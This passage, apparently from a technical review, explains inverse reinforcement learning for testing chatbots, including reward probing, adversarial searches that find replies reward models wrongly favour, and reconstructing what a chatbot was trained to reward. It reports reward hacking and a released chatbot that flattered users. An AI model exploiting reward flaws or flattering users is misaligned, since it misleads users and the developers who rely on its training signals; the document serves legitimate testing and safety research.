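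Without the recorded replies added in step 3, the algorithm could improve its objective without limit by raising a single reward. If a batch contains no sampled insult, nothing in the estimate of Z limits the insult's reward, while the staff's recorded insults push it up. Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that with small batches the objective often became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations. Weighting a demonstration requires its probability, which is unknown for human behaviour, so they estimated it by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the recorded movements. For conversations, a cloned language model could supply the estimate.

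The team also tested the method on a simulated moving point, using 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. The full method came close to both the average path and the amount of variation around it, which needs to be accurate for a tester looking for rare replies. Without the importance weights, the average path was similar but the variation was far too large, and without the entropy term there was no variation.

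### A reward that works only near its demonstrations

Finn, Levine and Abbeel then tried the method on a real robot with two tasks: placing a dish gently in a rack, and pouring almonds from one cup into another. People guided the robot's arm through each task 20 to 30 times. The researchers compared the method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that samples from a fixed policy.

| Task | Earlier method | Guided cost learning | Learned cost reused |
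|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring the almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A dish counted as a success if it ended up unbroken in the right slot. The pouring figure is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. The improvements are large, but they cover only two tasks. They also depended on a flexible cost function, since the method scored 0 percent on pouring when the team replaced the neural network with a simpler formula.

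The last column is the most relevant to testing chatbots. In the middle column, the robot kept updating its cost function while it practised with the target cup in the new position. In the last column, Finn, Levine and Abbeel kept the learned cost function fixed and used it to train a new policy for new positions, and the pouring score fell to 34 percent. They concluded that for complex movements the learned cost function explained the demonstrations only locally. They could still get a working robot by keeping the policy and discarding the cost function.

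A tester instead wants to keep the reward and use it to score replies that appear in no recording. Training adjusts the reward using only recorded and sampled replies, and the scores of all other replies are a side effect of those adjustments. A reward fitted to refund conversations would still score a reply telling someone to stop taking a medicine, though nothing in the recordings indicates what that score should be. If the score is high, the tester can't tell whether it reflects something about the staff or is an accident of the fit.

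Conversation also lacks some of the structure that helped the robot. To stop the cost function from overfitting, Finn, Levine and Abbeel penalised costs that changed abruptly during a movement and costs that didn't fall steadily as a demonstration went on. The second penalty assumes that demonstrations make steady progress towards a goal. This is reasonable for pouring almonds, but not for support conversations that turn nasty halfway through, which are the ones a tester most wants to learn from.

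### The same method as a discriminator

Guided cost learning looks quite different from training against a discriminator, but Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two are equivalent if the discriminator has a particular form. D depends on the human and policy probabilities of a reply, and an ordinary discriminator has to learn it from examples. A language model can report its own probability q for any reply, however, so only the human part is unknown. The special discriminator fills in q and uses the maximum-entropy model for the rest:

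D(y) = (exp(r(y)) / Z) / (exp(r(y)) / Z + q(y))

Training adjusts only r and Z. The proof has three parts. First, the Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Second, with that Z, the discriminator's loss changes r in the same direction as maximum-entropy IRL does. Third, a policy that maximises log D − log(1 − D) is also maximising its average reward plus its entropy, because

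log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)) = r(y) − log Z − log q(y)

and the average of −log q(y) is the policy's entropy.

Unlike GAIL, this method leaves testers with a useful score at the end. When the chatbot matches the staff perfectly, D is 0.5 for every reply under both methods, but r in the special discriminator still has the values −0.51, −1.20, −2.41 and −4.61, up to a constant. GAIL uses an unrestricted discriminator, so the reward cannot be recovered from D. The ideal r also stays the same while the policy improves, which Finn, Christiano and colleagues expected to make training more stable.

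They also suggested why learning a reward might be worthwhile even though cloning is much simpler. If a policy is too small to represent everything people do, cloning will make it spread its probability over all of that behaviour and also over things nobody would do. A flexible scoring function is easier to build than an equally flexible policy because it doesn't have to generate anything. A policy trained on such a score will concentrate on replies it can produce well, like the student in adversarial distillation. This argument was more persuasive when models were small than it is for current language models, which can represent a great deal of human behaviour.

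Their paper had no experiments, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested the special discriminator in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and got poor results. They applied it to whole sequences of actions in simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each task. On a four-legged walker called Ant, it scored 461, while GAIL scored 1,359 and the expert 1,538. On a running figure called Half-Cheetah, it did worse than acting at random. The team found that a discriminator of whole sequences easily overfits and gives the policy little useful guidance. The original robot method trained its policy differently and had extra penalties on the cost function, so these failures don't undermine its results, but they suggest that the adversarial version may also work poorly on whole conversations.

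Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial IRL, judges one action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

In this formula, f is the learned score and π(a | s) is the policy's probability for that action alone. Using single actions avoids the enormous weights of long sequences. Adversarial IRL scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, about as good as GAIL overall. The paper proves that after perfect training f(s, a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action, so the score measures how often the demonstrators do something, as in the refund example.

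### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even unlimited recordings of behaviour don't determine a unique reward. Adding the same amount to every reply's reward in a conversation multiplies both exp(r) and Z by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. As with the discriminator scores in adversarial distillation, we can therefore use the rewards to rank replies to one message but not to compare replies to different customers.

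The size of the rewards also depends on an assumption. The staff's 9 percent insult rate could come from careful people who only mildly dislike insulting customers, or from exhausted people who dislike it strongly but often lose control. If the model divides all rewards by a temperature, doubling both the rewards and the temperature doesn't change the behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL fixes the size of the rewards by setting the temperature to 1. We can't tell from the fitted reward for the insult whether the staff approve of insults or regret them.

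A further ambiguity appears when a reward covers a series of actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if we replace a reward r with

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state after the action, Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. They also proved that, without knowledge of how actions change the state, this is the only kind of change that always preserves the best policy.

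We can see the effect by rewarding the insult word by word, with γ = 1. Let Φ be −2.41 after "Learn", "Learn to" and "Learn to read", and zero elsewhere.

| Word | Original reward | After adding the Φ terms |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 0 | −2.41 |
| to | 0 | 0 |
| read, | 0 | 0 |
| idiot. | −2.41 | 0 |

Both columns add up to −2.41. A harmless reply beginning "Learn more about refunds" would lose 2.41 points at "Learn" and regain them at "more", so its total would not change either. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, even though one of them penalises a harmless word instead of the abusive one. A tester who uses word-level rewards to find where a reply goes wrong could therefore be badly misled.

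Fu and colleagues show that this ambiguity also matters when a reward is used in a new environment. In one task, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal, and the team then moved the wall's opening to the other side. Learned rewards that depended on both state and action still favoured the old route, which was now blocked, while a reward that depended only on the state favoured reaching the goal. In another task, the team disabled two of the walker's legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied over from GAIL.

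Two theorems in the paper explain the difference. If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned state-only reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment will also do so in others, provided the first environment meets a technical condition. To produce the right behaviour however the environment responds to actions, a reward must depend only on the state.

This remedy is hard to apply to text. A state-only reward in a maze doesn't depend on which way the agent turned, but the state in a conversation is the text so far, including every word the chatbot has written, so the reward can still copy the staff's habits word for word. The theorem's condition also fails. It treats two states as linked if both can directly follow the same earlier state, and it requires chains of these links to connect all states. Adding a token can produce each text from only one earlier text,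 so the links connect only texts that differ in their last token. A developer could instead base the reward only on the customer's messages. Such a reward might reflect the staff's aim of calming customers down and not merely their frequent apologies, but inferring it would require recordings in which the customers' reactions reveal that aim.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for dialogue

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke also applied adversarial IRL to open-ended conversation in the paper that introduced DG-AIL. Their main model, DG-AIRL, replaces the discriminator with a reward function that scores each word given the conversation and the words already written. Training raises the scores of human replies and lowers those of sampled replies, using the importance weights from guided cost learning. The policy learns to collect reward while keeping its entropy high. As in the 2017 method, cloning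 on human replies helps stabilize training.

The team trained its models on about 157,000 three-turn conversations from film scripts. In the main comparison, people saw a conversation with two possible replies and chose the more appropriate one, or neither.

| DG-AIRL compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| The 2017 adversarial method | 47% | 25% | 28% |
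| DG-AIL | 36% | 37% | 27% |

The first two results clearly favour DG-AIRL, but they don't show that learning a reward is the reason, because DG-AIRL also has an entropy term, which the other two models lack. DG-AIL is a better comparison because it has the entropy term but an ordinary discriminator. DG-AIRL's lead over DG-AIL is smaller, and it almost disappears in the ratings from 0 to 2, where DG-AIRL averaged 0.54 and DG-AIL 0.53. That difference is well within the sampling error for about 500 replies per model. For both models, 59 percent of replies received the lowest rating, which meant they were unusable.

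The raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss's kappa was about 0.23, lower than the agreement Ganguli and colleagues found on harmful attacks. The paper suggests that one or two lines of film dialogue were too little context for judging a reply. Whatever the cause, the experiment is weak evidence that the learned reward improved on a discriminator.

It is even weaker as evidence about finding harm. The instructions asked raters to consider whether a reply was relevant, natural, interesting and likely to keep the conversation going, and a witty insult could have done well on all four. A tester would use the learned reward to judge replies from other models, which Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke left to future work.

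### Learned rewards for large language models

Much of the later work on language models uses rewards learned from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Sun and van der Schaar count this as a form of IRL because it infers a hidden objective from human behaviour. Their view has mathematical support, since with only two replies to choose from, the maximum-entropy formula reduces to the one that Ganguli and colleagues fitted to their workers' choices.

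A person who picks the more harmful of two replies is judging harm, while a recording of a member of staff insulting a customer only shows how someone behaved. A reward learned from comparisons about harm can therefore separate the insult from the curt reply by how harmful they are, but a reward learned from recordings can do so only if the staff's habits happen to match the definition of harm. Sun and van der Schaar argue that comparisons are also easier to collect, since choosing between two replies takes less effort than writing a good one.

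Since 2025, several teams have returned to learning rewards from demonstrations alone. One difficulty is that a discriminator can often distinguish an expert's text from a model's by style, without learning anything about quality. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics, science and medical questions, and changed the discriminator's examples to address this problem. The "good" class contained the expert solutions and any model solutions that reached the expert's answer. The "bad" class contained the model's other solutions and expert solutions into which the team had inserted errors. Because both classes included both styles, style was much less useful for telling them apart.

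The best of three versions of this method beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. Using the learned reward to pick one of 16 sampled solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The version that rewarded only the end of a solution usually trained the best policies. Rewarding every token gives more detailed feedback, but it did best in only one combination, which suggests that the word-level rewards of DG-AIRL may be hard to train well.

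A tester can't copy the approach directly, because an insult has no final answer to compare with an expert's. The tester could instead sort the replies by harm, putting harmless replies from both staff and chatbot in one class and harmful replies from both in the other. But someone would have to judge every reply first, and the result would be an ordinary harm classifier.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the learned reward easier to read by using a language model to write reward functions as computer code and repeatedly improving the versions that best explain the demonstrations. In principle, a tester could read the finished code and find a fault, such as a bonus for hostile replies, without sampling any replies. The team tested the method on simulated robots, a simple grid world and tasks on Android phones, but not on conversations, where properties such as rudeness are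 much harder to express in code.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) came closer to what a tester needs. Its method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a language-model judge. A simple discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's replies using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output, and anyone can inspect how much each property contributes to it.

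In the refund example, such a reward could reveal the staff's bad habit. If the only property were whether a reply contains an insult, an insult would raise the log-odds that a human wrote the reply by 0.63, and a developer would see that the reward favours abuse. But like any discriminator score, this number depends on the chatbot, and it would become negative if the chatbot insulted customers more often than the staff did. The number also depends on the judge, so the reward will omit any kind of harm that the judge misses.

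Wiliński and colleagues trained a small open model on 4,000 of the demonstrations that GPT‑5.1 had written for adults and for children. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained model's replies with those of the original model. Leaving out ties, the trained model won 79.0 percent of comparisons after cloning and 85.8 percent after cloning followed by PARED. When the team instead trained the cloned model to maximise the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, it won only 73.8 percent. Learning how the demonstrations balanced these properties therefore worked better than pushing both scores up. However, the comparisons measured which reply was better overall, and the paper gives no rate of harmful replies for any of these models.

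The reward was much better for telling demonstrations from model replies than for choosing between replies from the same model. In a separate test with a larger open model, a random demonstration scored higher than a random model reply 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. But when the reward was used to pick the best of 16 replies to a prompt, the chosen reply beat a random alternative in only 58.2 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. Wiliński and colleagues think this is partly because the 16 replies were very similar. A tester who scores many replies from one chatbot faces this harder task, so high accuracy in telling human from machine is a poor guide to how useful the reward will be.

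## Probing a learned reward for bad replies

A learned reward can score any reply, whether or not the chatbot wrote it. Reward probing uses this to look for bad replies that score highly:

1. Learn a reward function from recorded conversations.
2. Gather replies to score. They can come from the recordings, the chatbot, a list of replies that break the harm definition, or a program that strings words together at random.
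3. Score the replies and sort them, keeping replies to different messages apart if their scores aren't comparable.
4. Read the highest-scoring replies and pick out the bad ones.

Scoring a reply takes little computation, so a tester can examine replies that the chatbot would produce only once in millions of samples. The hard part comes after step 4, when the tester has to work out what a high-scoring bad reply means for the chatbot.

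### A small trial on film dialogue

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar tried reward probing in *Limitation Learning*. They posted the paper in August 2025 with a comment dating it to 2021, and the models are small even by 2021 standards.

Their recordings were lines from film scripts in the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus. They reduced conversation to one line and one reply, each at most five tokens long, with a vocabulary of 1,929 tokens. They replaced details such as names and times with placeholders. Full stops (41,324 uses) and question marks (27,176) were by far the most common tokens, compared with 9,447 uses of "you".

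The policy was a recurrent network, like the generator in the 2017 dialogue method. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar first trained it by behavioural cloning, going 30 times through more than 8,000 pairs of lines and replies. They then trained it with GAIL on 12,000 randomly chosen lines, updating the discriminator five times for each update of the policy. With D as the probability that a reply is human, the reward was

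r = −log(1 − D)

A reply with a D of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69, one with 0.99 gets 4.6, and one with 0.9999 gets 9.2. The reward has no upper limit, and the highest-reward replies are the ones the discriminator most confidently classifies as human, whether or not they are.

The paper has a mistake in its description of the training. It says that the discriminator minimises

E_π[log(1 − D)] + E_human[log D]

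but this is the sum that a GAIL discriminator should maximise. A discriminator that minimised it would learn to label the policy's replies as human and the film replies as machine-written, and the policy would earn the most for its least human output. The results don't look like that, so the slip is probably in the text and not in the code.

### What scored high and what scored low

The highest and lowest scores both tended to occur where the film reply was a question. In the high-scoring cases the policy had usually written some words and a question mark, and in the low-scoring cases it had written only question marks. For example, the script's reply to "turn around!" is "what?", but the policy answered with three question marks and got one of the lowest scores. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that the discriminator had learned to reward the presence of words as well as punctuation.

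The high-scoring replies were also poor. When a character demanded that someone speak a certain language, the policy answered "no said speak", followed by a placeholder for a nationality, and this reply received one of its highest scores. The policy was still incoherent after training. It answered "how's everything?" with "it's everything treat them" after cloning and "it's everything family" after GAIL.

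Kasmanoff and Zalkikar then fed the discriminator random strings of five tokens and compared their rewards with those for the film replies and the policy's replies. Most of the random strings scored low, but a few scored highly although they made no sense. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar treat these few as their most important finding. One plausible cause is that the discriminator rewards the presence of words, a pattern already seen with the question marks, which would let some random strings of words score highly.

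The film replies and the policy's replies had similar rewards, which Kasmanoff and Zalkikar found encouraging. They also report that the discriminator separated the two groups effectively. These results are hard to reconcile, because a discriminator that separates two groups well gives them different scores. If the scores were similar, the discriminator had come to give nearly all replies the same score, and small errors could have decided which strings scored highest.

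### Whether the probe caught harmful replies

In their conclusion, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar say they are the first to show how GAIL can measure a dialogue model's tendency to produce harmful replies, and that imitation and inverse reinforcement learning are one way to catch such replies before release. The experiment doesn't support these claims. Nobody labelled any reply as harmful, and the replies in the paper's tables are incoherent, not abusive or dangerous. The only chatbot in the study was the small policy the team trained for it.

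Random strings are also a poor way to look for harmful replies. A vocabulary of 1,929 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10^16 strings of five tokens. Even if a billion of them were coherent insults, a random sample of 100,000 strings would have a 0.4 percent chance of containing one. Random probing can therefore show that a reward has faults, but nearly all the examples it finds will be nonsense.

To test whether a reward favours harm, a tester should choose which replies to score. For example, they can take messages from a labelled collection such as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, pair a harmful and a harmless reply to each message, and count how often the harmful reply scores higher.

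Kasmanoff and Zalkikar are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They call the work "just the beginning" and describe high-scoring bad replies as possible cases for future study. They also note that GAIL is an imitation method, so its reward is only a proxy for the true one, and suggest guided cost learning as the next step.

That suggestion would fix one of the problems, because the reward from guided cost learning doesn't become flat. But random strings don't appear in the recordings, so their scores would still be a side effect of the fit.

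They also propose replacing the small policy with a large language model, such as GPT‑3. GAIL would then train the large model further, so the tester would be studying a changed version of the chatbot. It would be better to leave the chatbot unchanged and train only the discriminator, on human replies and the chatbot's replies.

### Three explanations for a high-scoring bad reply

A bad reply can score highly because people in the recordings said such things, or because the discriminator makes errors on unfamiliar input. It may also be something the chatbot would say, and a tester can expect a failure after release only in that case.

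The score alone doesn't settle which explanation is right, and an accurate score can even point the wrong way. For an ideal discriminator, the reward that Kasmanoff and Zalkikar used is

r = log(1 + human probability / chatbot probability)

Like D, the learned reward is high for replies that people give more often than the chatbot does. Faults that only the chatbot makes are therefore among the lowest-scoring replies. In *Limitation Learning*, for example, the policy produced strings of question marks, and the discriminator gave them low scores. A tester should read the lowest-scoring replies as well as the highest.

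For a random string, both probabilities in the formula are close to zero, and the string appears in neither set of training examples. The discriminator still returns a number, based on whatever features the string shares with replies it has seen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar weakness in reward models for large language models. Some replies scored highly because they had the surface patterns of good reasoning, even though they lacked essential parts of a correct solution, while others that followed the task properly scored low.

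### Telling the explanations apart

Two checks separate the explanations. The tester searches the recordings for the reply and for close variants of it, and then computes the chatbot's own probability for the reply. Suppose a larger version of the refund test turns up four bad replies with high scores (the figures are invented):

| Reply | Share of recorded replies | Chatbot's probability | Explanation |
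|---|---|---|---|
| "Learn to read, idiot." | 9% | 5% | A staff habit that the chatbot shares |
| "Stop wasting my time." | 3% | 0.000001% | A staff habit that the chatbot lacks |
| "Your bank stole it." | None | 2% | A fault of the chatbot's own |
| "Idiot the ten refund is." | None | Below 10^−15 | A scoring error |

The first and third replies predict failures. The second is a warning about the recordings, because a chatbot later trained on them could pick up the habit. The probe found the fault in the third reply by luck, since an accurate discriminator would have given that reply a low score.

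Whether a tester can ignore a small probability depends on how often customers send the message. If 1,000 customers a day ask about a late refund, a reply with a probability of one in a million will appear about once in three years. But if the same insult can be worded in 200 ways, each with a probability of one in 100,000, customers will receive it twice a day on average. The probability of a single wording is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of the insult, and the tester should also sample replies and have a judge count every version of it.

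The calculation has to use the released chatbot's settings. If the company doesn't reveal its chatbot's token probabilities, the tester has to rely on sampling.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar could have made both checks, since they had the film scripts and a policy that gives each token a probability. They reported neither check for the random strings. Most of those strings were probably scoring errors that the policy would almost never have generated.

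### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Bad replies with high scores matter more when a developer plans to train a chatbot on the reward. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a bad reply that the chatbot almost never gives now can become a real fault. Researchers call it reward hacking when a chatbot learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Much recent work on probing therefore focuses on reward models trained on people's choices between replies.

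Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used a complete search instead of random sampling. They had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

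The models scored words differently, even when they came from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes. Another scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learn to mark down the words themselves because they appear more often in replies that people reject when comparing them for harmlessness.

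A chatbot trained on such a reward might avoid mentioning these groups even where the mention would be harmless. A tester who read only the highest-scoring replies would miss this.

The team also compared the rewards with the choices of 12,515 people on a website where users say which of two things they rank higher. Agreement was modest overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation was 0.19 for the 100 things people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People put the Holocaust last, but most models placed it much higher. These reward models therefore seem better at ranking good answers than bad ones, which is a drawback for a tester who wants to rank replies by harm. But the website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words.

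Longer replies can't be searched exhaustively, so the team used an algorithm that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the same question, strings of two or three tokens scored above 9, about twice the best single token. They were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks and punctuation added. When the team asked for the best thing ever without limiting the answer to one word, a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" scored 9.68. The high-scoring nonsense in *Limitation Learning* was therefore not only due to small models.

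Christian and colleagues also looked at the probabilities chatbots gave to possible answers. The most likely tokens tended to be ordinary openings such as "The" and "A" rather than the words that reward models scored highest. This is a good reason to check a chatbot's own probabilities before treating a high reward score as a prediction of what it will say.

### Scores inherited from the underlying model

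Searching the recordings can miss the source of a score, because a reward model starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences between reward models to this starting point. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical human preferences. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce it substantially.

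The paper also gives the formula for how an ideal training process would turn a reward into a new chatbot:

new probability of y = old probability of y · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here β sets how closely the training follows the reward, and Z is the partition function. Suppose a bad reply scores 10 points more than all the others and β is 1. Training then multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so a reply that starts at a probability of one in a million ends up at about 2 percent. A nonsense string that starts at 10^−15 remains negligible. If β is 3, the multiplier is about 10^13, and the nonsense string reaches about 1 percent. Whether a scoring error becomes a fault therefore depends on the reply's starting probability and on β.

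Christian and colleagues encountered the problem of meaningless strings when they compared two language models by the difference in their log probabilities for each token. Some of the largest differences belonged to junk tokens that neither model would produce. If one model gives a token a probability of 10^−12 and the other 10^−9, the difference is 6.9, compared with 0.69 for a word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The team solved this by multiplying each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.000000003 for the junk token and 0.21 for the word.

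To test the correction, they trained a model to favour ten words connected with authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than every alternative they tried. A tester could use similar weights to remove impossible strings from a probe's results. But the weights are less suitable for ranking what remains, because they also push rare harmful replies down the list.

### Training a model to find the errors

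A policy can learn to search for a reward's mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained one to write replies that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If R₁ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt, the policy receives

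R₁ − λ · R₂

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. With λ at 10, a reply that both models score at 2 earns −18, while a reply that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −1 earns 11. The policy therefore looks for replies on which the two models disagree, and not simply for the highest scores.

The team tested the method on three leading reward models and had four people compare the resulting replies with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if the people preferred the reply with the lower reward. The table compares the method with synonym replacement and with training an ordinary policy on the reward for far too long.

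| Reward model | Synonyms | Training too long | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each figure comes from about 50 examples, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to replies without punctuation. Automated judges sometimes missed the problem. A 405-billion-parameter language model counted only 24 percent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, while people counted 83 percent.

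Disagreement between reward models was useful for spotting bad replies only when the replies were strange. In a simulation with a known true reward, disagreement had almost no relation to the quality of ordinary replies (correlation −0.05). Among replies from the trained search, the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant a worse reply. A tester can similarly confirm a scoring error by training a second discriminator and comparing the two scores, but this fails if both discriminators make the same mistake.

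Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data as examples of bad replies and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained on the repaired reward kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. The process took about three times as much computation as standard training.

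The success rates measure how easily a search can find errors in a reward, not how often a chatbot would make them. The study also looked for poor replies in general and did not measure harm. A tester could aim the search at harm by replacing the second reward model with a harm judge. The policy would then also learn to write harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, so people would have to check the replies it found.

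### Keeping the search close to plausible replies

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, came closer to a search for harm. They used two collections of human preferences about safety and looked for harmful replies that a reward model scores above harmless ones. To keep the replies harmful, they trained a language model on the same preferences with the labels swapped, so that it learned to write the replies people had rejected. At each step this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

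r(reply so far) + α · log(probability of the token)

The first part favours replies with high rewards. The second part, weighted by α, keeps the text close to what the harmful model would plausibly write. The reward model learned from complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones are only rough.

The search worked better than random changes and prompted rewrites at finding harmless replies that scored too low. For harmful replies that scored too high, which matter more to a tester, it did only about as well as these simpler methods and covered fewer cases. A tester may therefore do best to start with the simpler methods.

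The reward models in this study also made errors on unaltered test pairs, giving the better reply the higher score only 63 percent of the time for one collection and 69 percent for the other. Some of these errors may reflect disagreements among the people who labelled the pairs. After Pathmanathan and Huang added the replies from their search to the training data, the reward models handled padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words better on average, but their accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by one or two points.

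### Finding the pattern behind the errors

Researchers have begun to use language models to look for what high-scoring bad replies have in common. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of scored replies, tested the explanations by changing the replies, and found six features that seemed to raise the reward without improving the reply, including unnecessary detail and impressive-sounding language. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a language model groups of high- and low-scoring replies and asks for flaws that only the high-scoring ones have. The instructions let the model return an empty list, which should make it less likely to invent a flaw.

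A tester who suspects a flaw can check for it directly by writing pairs of replies that differ only in that respect and comparing their scores. Similarly altered inputs have exposed problems in many reward models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 models and suggests that some may depend more on matching words than on meaning. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured known biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, overconfidence and flattery.

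A version of ChatGPT that flattered users was released in April 2025. A developer can test for flattery before training begins by scoring pairs of replies that give the same advice with and without compliments.

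## Reconstructing what an existing chatbot was trained to favour

A developer can probe a reward model before training a chatbot on it, but testers who receive only the finished chatbot cannot. Even the developer may not know what the chatbot learned, because several reward signals can combine in unexpected ways, as they did in the GPT‑4o update that flattered users. Since 2024, a few teams have tried to use a chatbot's replies to infer the reward it was trained on.

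The methods in this section use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the target chatbot as the demonstrator. A reward function fitted to the chatbot's replies should describe what its training made it favour, whereas one fitted to recordings of human staff describes the staff.

### Comparing a chatbot with its earlier self

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Send a set of prompts to the target model and collect its replies.
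2. Pair each reply with a contrasting one, normally from the same model before its reinforcement learning.
3. Fit a reward function that scores the target model's reply above the contrasting one.
4. Test the reward on new pairs.
5. Train a fresh copy of the earlier model on the fitted reward and see whether the target model's behaviour returns.

The contrast in step 2 is needed because much of a chatbot's behaviour has nothing to do with its rewards. It writes grammatical English mainly because the text it first learned from was grammatical. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, make the comparison precise by reversing the formula for ideal training, which multiplies each reply's old probability by the exponential of its reward. With the reward in suitable units, this gives

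r(y) = log(probability of y after training / probability before) + a constant

Suppose we have the refund chatbot from before its reinforcement learning (the "before" column is invented):

| Reply | Before | After | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.51 |
| Curt | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.10 |
| Insult | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Nonsense | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 |

The training discouraged insults, but the trained chatbot still insults 5 percent of customers. The reconstructed reward measures how much training changed a reply's probability, so a tester can't use it to work out how often the chatbot insults customers now. If the earlier model had also insulted 5 percent of customers, the insult's score would be zero and the tester would see no sign of a problem.

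The method is therefore suited to finding faults that a reward introduced, such as GPT‑4o's flattery. It will probably miss faults that came from the original training text and remained after later training, such as the DeepMind chatbot giving out real phone numbers.

Beigi and colleagues fit the reward without computing any probabilities. They show the reward function one reply from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and train it to pick out the first. If the replies score r₁ to r₅, the chance that reply i is the one from the trained model is

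exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r₅))

The constant in the reward and the earlier model's probabilities both cancel. With two replies and the rewards in the table, a helpful reply shown next to an insult has a 77 percent chance of having come from the trained model.

This approach needs samples from both versions. The developer has these, but outside testers can get them only if the developer has also published the earlier version, as some do with open models.

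### How closely the rewards match

To check the method, researchers train a model on a reward they know, reconstruct the reward from the model's behaviour, and compare the two. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began with a very simple case, a small model that completed sentences of the form "The … is …" with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of its 500 adjectives came from a list of toxic words, and afterwards none did. A reward reconstructed from this change separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90.

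The team's main experiment used two language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which they trained to write less toxic text. They fitted rewards by maximum-margin IRL, which tries to make the preferred text score higher than the other by at least a set amount. They report that the rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 84 and 89 percent accuracy. Results in an appendix imply lower accuracies of about 75 and 85 percent. On 500 test comments, half of them toxic, the smaller model's reward caught only 50 percent of the toxic comments and passed 99 percent of the non-toxic ones. The larger model's reward caught 95 percent and passed 74 percent.

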